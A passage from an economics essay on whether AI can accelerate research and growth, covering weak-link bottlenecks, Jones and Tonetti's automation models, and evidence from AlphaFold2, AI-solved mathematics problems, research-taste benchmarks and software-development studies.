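William MacAskill, a philosopher, and Fin Moorhouse have argued that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. At 1.5 percent a year, a century of progress multiplies productivity by about 4.4. If β is 3, fitting this into ten years would require research effort to rise tenfold at once and then almost 90-fold more as ideas got harder to find, or nearly 900-fold in all. Societies could not train that many researchers in a decade. They might be able to run that many copies of an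 AI system, but the copies would need to do every essential part of the research.

### Weak links

Charles Jones, who co-wrote the study that estimated β, expects a much slower acceleration. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide which calculation to run and which hypothesis to test. Jones calls such tasks weak links because, when output requires every task, it can grow only as fast as the slowest task allows.

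Suppose a project needs one day of software work and nine days of other work. If AI makes the software work instant, the project takes nine days instead of ten. The team then completes 11 percent more projects a year, and further improvements in software don't increase that gain.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a general formula. If AI performs some tasks with infinite productivity and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

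(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here, s is the share of GDP that the economy spends on those tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. The ten-day project corresponds to an s of 10 percent and a σ of 0.5. The table applies the formula to other cases.

| Tasks that AI performs with infinite productivity | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
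|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third of GDP | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of GDP | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% of GDP | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

In Jones's slides on *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), infinite software makes the United States only 2 percent richer, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5. The gain is below 1 percent with the lower values that Jones and Tonetti prefer. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the published article estimates that automating all cognitive labour raises GDP by 19 percent. In that estimate, cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs, and the result matches a σ of 0.2.

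These calculations hold the supply of every other task fixed. That hardly matters for software, but it probably makes them understate the gain from automating large parts of the economy. Millions of people who no longer did office work could move into nursing, construction or laboratory work, which would strengthen the remaining weak links.

History gives some support to a low σ. Computers became vastly cheaper, yet Jones shows that information technology has stayed at a few percent of US output since 1985. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought so much more of it that its share would have risen steeply. US income per person has also grown at close to 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet. Jones suggests that AI may be the latest in a line of great inventions that have kept growth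 from slowing.

### How fast growth might accelerate

Weak links limit output only until they are automated, so long-run growth depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87 percent of TFP growth in American private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have occurred if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950. The main benefit of automation is that it moves tasks from people to machines, which improve much faster. In the model's projections, automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation.

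Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. In the slower one, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at a given task. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be if growth had stayed constant. In the faster future, machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. In the March 2026 version, growth is near 10 percent by 2040 and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always perform some essential tasks. The May revision barely changes the slower future but raises growth in the faster one to 13 percent by 2040.

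The difference between the two futures depends on θ and β. Jones and Tonetti take a β of 3 from Bloom and colleagues. Their calibrations imply a θ of about 2.85 in the slow case and 6.2 in the fast one, so the slow case falls just short of the threshold. Its growth rate would eventually approach 19 percent, but so gradually that it makes almost no difference this century. For the next 75 years, the slow case looks the same whether machines eventually perform every task or people keep 3 percent of them forever.

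The calibrations rest on some fragile measurements. To measure how much work firms had automated, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list essential tasks in each industry and judge which ones machines performed each year. They call this measurement "heroic". When they halved the resulting automation rate, the minimum estimate of machines' advantage in private business fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. They also chose the rate at which people improve, 0.5 percent a year, partly by introspection. The two futures are better read as illustrations of what weak links can do than as forecasts.

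Economists disagree about how much AI will raise productivity growth even over the next ten years. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth, and a reply in which Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.7 points.

### What the disagreement turns on

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement to weak links. The models also differ in how they treat research. In Jones and Tonetti's model, research uses the same mix of goods as the rest of the economy, so AI cannot automate research any sooner than it automates nursing or electrical wiring. Davidson and colleagues separate the sectors, so AI can take over software research while people still do nearly all of the work elsewhere. This is more realistic for AI software, since writing and testing code requires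 little nursing or electrical work. Separating them also means software could improve explosively for some years before the wider economy grew much faster.

Jones doubts that automation will reach the last tasks quickly. People may keep some work for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. Self-driving cars completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in 2005, and they are still spreading more than twenty years later.

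Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) is the strongest reply, and forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match typical workers at general physical labour by about 2030, and argues that σ will matter little once people are no longer the weak links. The post also makes a fair criticism of the slow calibration, which is that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before recent AI could have had much effect on them. The forecast for robots is much weaker, because it mostly assumes that AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks will extend to physical ones. Bayesian Investor accepts that other limits, such as energy, would remain.

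Davidson and colleagues found that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's fast case leads to a similar conclusion, so the two sides disagree more about how soon AI could do the last essential tasks than about whether growth could explode.

Research has weak links too. Benjamin Jones, who proposed the burden of knowledge, has suggested that bottlenecks may limit growth even when AI automates research and development. Suppose AI did 90 percent of research, measured by cost, at infinite speed. With σ at 0.5, research effort would be 10 times as high and productivity would end up 2.15 times as high, as in the example of the overnight jump. With σ at 0.3, research effort would be 2.7 times as high and productivity would end up 1.39 times as high. Both would be one-time gains, because the remaining 10 percent of the work would still depend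 on people.

Even if AI did all the thinking, research would still need experiments. Drug researchers must wait to see whether patients survive, and plant breeders must wait for crops to grow. AI research depends on computing power, and if the stock of chips is fixed, experiments and AI researchers compete for it. If computing for experiments made up half the cost of AI research and σ were 0.5, unlimited thinking could at most double the pace of progress. θ would then fall towards zero as AI researchers became more plentiful, and the feedback would disappear.

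More efficient software could keep the loop going, since it also lets the same chips run more experiments. That works well for small tests, but less well if important results appear only in the largest training runs, which companies would make as large as their chips allowed. β is hard to estimate for AI software because AI companies have expanded their research staff and their computing power at the same time, which obscures how much each contributed to past progress. An error of a few tenths would be enough to change the answer, because with θ at 1, a β of 0.8 leads to an explosion and a β of 1.25 does not.

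GDP may also be a poor measure of what AI researchers achieve. Conversable Economist raises the possibility that AI-based research could give people now alive several more decades of healthy life, which could matter more for well-being than any effect on total growth.

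## What AI has done to research so far

AI can help scientists produce more papers without making important discoveries more frequent, and discoveries can take decades to affect economic growth. Output per scientist, discoveries and growth therefore need separate evidence. By late 2026, AI had clearly saved scientists time and solved famous problems in mathematics. Its effect on laboratory science was mixed, and its effect on productivity growth was still hard to detect.

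### Time saved and papers published

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google, drew on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and a survey of over 600 scientists. Those surveyed reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into research.

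If scientists now do 47 hours' work in a 40-hour week, research effort rises by about 17 percent. Research effort already has to grow by about 4.5 percent a year to keep growth steady, so this gain equals less than four years of the usual increase.

Seven hours is probably an overestimate. The scientists estimated their own time savings, and the online panels that recruited them may have attracted frequent AI users, as the journalist Peter Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Of those who saved time, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output.

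The survey also gives some direct evidence of weak links. About 44 percent of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41 percent reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses.

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025, using a language model to identify research that had used AI from the papers' titles and abstracts. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations.

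Much of that gap may come from selection. Ambitious scientists in well-funded laboratories probably adopt new tools sooner, and they would publish more anyway. AI use is also visible only in published papers, so a prolific scientist has more chances to be counted as a user. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage persisted among scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Kusumegi and others analyzed 2.1 million preprints and found a smaller effect, with language model use associated with a 24 to 89 percent increase in output per researcher, depending on the field and the author's background (cited in Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, 2026).

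Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by placing each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63 percent less of this space than batches of other papers, mainly because AI research concentrates on topics with plentiful data. This difference between two kinds of paper does not show that science as a whole has narrowed by that much. AI papers made up only 0.75 percent of the sample, and most used methods older than today's chatbots.

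AI papers also had smaller teams, averaging 5.6 authors instead of 6.9. The burden of knowledge theory predicts smaller teams if AI can do the work of specialists, although projects that mostly analyse existing data may need fewer people anyway.

### Whether more papers mean more progress

In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor compare science to a highway where a toll booth causes the delay. Adding lanes brings more cars to the booth but gets no more of them through. They argue that AI is adding lanes by speeding up the production of papers, while something else limits progress.

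Scientists' attention is part of the bottleneck. They can read only so many papers a year, so when a field publishes too many, they fall back on the famous ones and overlook unfamiliar ideas.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread errors and keep bad theories in use longer. They had already found that mistakes in the use of machine learning affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. A model can predict well without explaining anything. Astronomers who believed that the Sun circled the Earth predicted the planets' movements accurately by adding more and more small circles to the orbits, but better predictions of this kind would not have shown them that the Earth moves.

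The argument about attention is persuasive for academic science, where other scientists decide which ideas survive. It applies less to a company that uses AI to design a better battery, since customers can judge the battery without reading a paper. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a shortage of easy discoveries explains much of the slowdown, because new fields keep opening up. But new fields opened throughout the twentieth century, and Bloom and colleagues still found that research productivity fell across the whole economy.

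Evidence on the quality of the extra papers is mixed. Castellacci and colleagues conclude in their review that AI-assisted work shows gains in publications and citations, but that the evidence on novelty and breakthroughs is ambiguous or negative. They cite an audit of medical papers that found one invented reference per 277 papers in early 2026, ten times the 2023 rate. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), however, associates AI use with greater novelty as well as more citations, especially where researchers adapted AI to the problems of their own field. Novelty can increase even if the range of topics narrows, because a paper in a crowded area can still combine familiar elements in a new way.

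Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, gave AI systems small sets of related papers from 155 research areas and asked them for novel research ideas. The resulting 219,655 ideas were 7.5 percent less varied than human papers from the same areas. The AI ideas were less varied in every one of the 12 fields except mathematics.

Combining ideas from different AI models did not match the variety of the human papers. Using a more capable model did not close the gap either. GPT-5.4, the strongest of the five, had one of the largest shortfalls, at about 11 percent. This is some of the first direct evidence that copies of an AI system provide fewer independent attempts than there are copies. The shortfall is modest, however, and people could offset it by running many more copies, as long as the ideas do not all miss the same unexplored areas.

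### AlphaFold2 and the study of proteins

The best evidence on discoveries in laboratory science concerns AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Determining one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost more than $100,000. From 2021 researchers could look up predictions for hundreds of thousands of proteins, and by 2022 for more than 200 million. Because the release was sudden, economists can compare proteins for which the predictions added much to existing knowledge with those for which they added little.

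Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, followed 530,495 proteins, of which fewer than 5 percent had an experimental structure before AlphaFold2. They measured how much of each protein AlphaFold2 could predict with high confidence and tested whether experiments increased more for the well-predicted proteins after its release. For a fully predicted protein, the number of experimental structures that laboratories added to the public archive rose by 41 percent. Additions rose by 64 percent for proteins already in the archive, but first structures for proteins not yet in it did not increase.

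Laboratories therefore learned more about familiar proteins, such as how they change shape or bind to a drug, and contributed fewer structures from unfamiliar families. Mohnen and Gans warn that this could weaken later AI systems, which will be trained on the results of those experiments. AlphaFold2 predicts best where scientists already knew most, so their comparison is not a true experiment. They allowed for different trends in well-studied proteins, but interest in those proteins could have revived for some other reason.

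Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, looked beyond the structures themselves and found a more encouraging result. The total number of new experimental structures had hardly changed, but basic research on proteins that had no structure before AlphaFold2 rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to research on proteins that already had one. Basic research here includes papers on what a protein does or which diseases involve it.

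The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Both estimate differences between groups of proteins, so the 41 percent rise could come partly from laboratories switching between proteins, without much change in the total. They also count different things. Researchers who determine structures did more work on familiar proteins, while biologists who only use structures moved toward less familiar ones.

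Hill and Stein found no increase over three years in early tests of possible drugs against the newly predicted proteins, although their estimates are imprecise and companies do not publish many of their tests. AlphaFold2 made getting a protein structure, once an expensive step of research, almost free. The next step grew by at most 40 percent relative to the comparison group, which is valuable but far smaller than the fall in the cost of a structure.

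Evidence from other laboratories is thinner than it once seemed, because in 2025 MIT disowned *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a widely cited 2024 study of AI in a materials laboratory.

### Famous problems in mathematics

AI's clearest discoveries so far are in mathematics. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released solutions to two problems in optimisation. The researcher Sophie Huiberts calls them the field's two big open problems in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). Both concern linear programming, a method for making the best use of limited resources, for example when assigning crews to flights. The constraints define a many-sided solid in many dimensions, and an optimal solution lies at one of its corners.

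One result is an efficient algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the input numbers have. The other disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path along the edges of a polyhedron always connects any two of its corners. Lean, a program that checks proofs, confirmed the disproof.

An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, appeared the same month. On 2 December Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras describes in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026). In a space with finitely many dimensions (two or more, using complex numbers), every linear transformation maps at least one line into itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether something similar holds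 in the standard infinite-dimensional space. Anthropic's model found a counterexample, which a five-page paper explains.

Mathematics suits AI unusually well. A computer can check a proof line by line, so an AI system can make thousands of attempts and discard the failures without taking up anyone's time. Proofs also require no lab work, clinical trials or field trials. By contrast, as Hall points out, a biologist who receives a predicted protein function still has to make the protein and test it in a living system. In terms of weak links, AI can do nearly all the tasks a proof requires.

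Even so, the results show that experts can fail for decades to solve a problem that has a short solution. Researchers may overestimate how thoroughly they have exhausted a field. AI systems are probably trying combinations of ideas that people rarely tried, or following them much further. If they were only adding more draws from the same pool of ideas, as in the simple model of record-breaking, they would be unlikely to solve so many famous problems within a few weeks.

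The successes are weaker evidence about β. AI companies announce the problems they solve but rarely the ones they don't, so the cost per discovery is unknown. Perhaps the systems quickly solved the problems best suited to them, and the rest will be much harder. A famous proof also may not raise productivity. Existing methods solve most practical linear programs quickly, so the new algorithm may make no noticeable difference to airlines for years.

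### How well AI does research on its own

To multiply the number of effective researchers, AI has to choose and interpret experiments as well as carry them out. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model under test designed each experiment and drew conclusions from it, while a separate AI agent wrote the code so programming ability would not affect the result. The study compared each model with the best attempt on each problem by 24 human experts.

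The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the experts' scores with 2.3 times less computing for experiments, at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt. The 2.3 figure is uncertain because it is based on only eight problems, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration, so the forecast depends heavily on which measure is used.

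This result bears on whether a fixed stock of chips would limit AI research. A model that needs half as many experiments to reach the same result in effect doubles the chips available for experiments, which loosens that limit. However, the problems were small, and each attempt used at most 40 hours on a single advanced chip. Skill at that scale may not carry over to the largest training runs.

The research group Epoch AI reported much less favourable results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important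 findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

The main difference between the two tests is probably the goal. *TasteVal* sets the problem and provides a score, so a model can measure whether an experiment has helped. Epoch AI's staff have to decide what is worth saying and when an analysis is good enough, without a score to guide them.

Other tests fit this explanation. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. The best model agreed with experienced researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50 percent, and people would reach an estimated 77 percent.

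An AI system that can solve problems but not choose them still adds to research effort, because people can supply the problems. But human judgement then limits how many AI researchers one person can usefully direct.

### From code to software, and from software to growth

AI's output is easiest to follow to its users in software, although most software development is not research. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier and compared what the two did next. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work alone.

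| Stage of production | Increase after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | about 1,600% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Software releases | 30% |

Each stage needs more human judgement than the one before, so the gain shrinks. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it. This is close to the low values that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy, although it describes a single industry and different tasks.

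The number of new apps rose in most of the four large marketplaces that the study examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Either the additional apps were not very good or users had trouble finding them. The second possibility resembles the view of Fort and colleagues that growth, not ideas, has become harder to find. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which could bring some of the largest benefits.

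AI has so far affected the economy mainly through spending. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the effects of the stock market boom. Construction would raise GDP even if AI led to no discoveries. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

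The absence of a clear rise in productivity growth is weak evidence that AI has failed to speed up research. If every scientist gained seven hours a week, the idea production function implies that annual productivity growth would rise from 1.5 percent to just under 1.8 percent at first. Productivity growth varies by more than this increase from year to year, and new ideas take time to spread through the economy.

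### Bottlenecks not yet tested

The studies so far have found bottlenecks in laboratory work, checking, human review and the choice of questions, but they don't establish how long each will last. Better models could take over much of the checking and review, but faster laboratory work would require cheap robots that can handle many kinds of experiment. A Stanford researcher whom Hall interviewed said that existing automated laboratories are expensive and mostly limited to some kinds of chemistry.

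There is still almost no evidence on whether clinical trials will limit how much AI can speed up drug development. AlphaFold2's predictions have been widely available only since 2021, and a new drug usually takes more than a decade to reach patients. If AI supplies many more promising drugs, hospitals may lack the patients and staff to test them all.

The studies also do not estimate β for a field in which AI does most of the research. Mathematics could provide the first such estimate if AI companies published how much computing they used on both the problems they solved and those they failed to solve. If the computing needed for each new result rose steeply, AI would be facing the same diminishing returns as human researchers.
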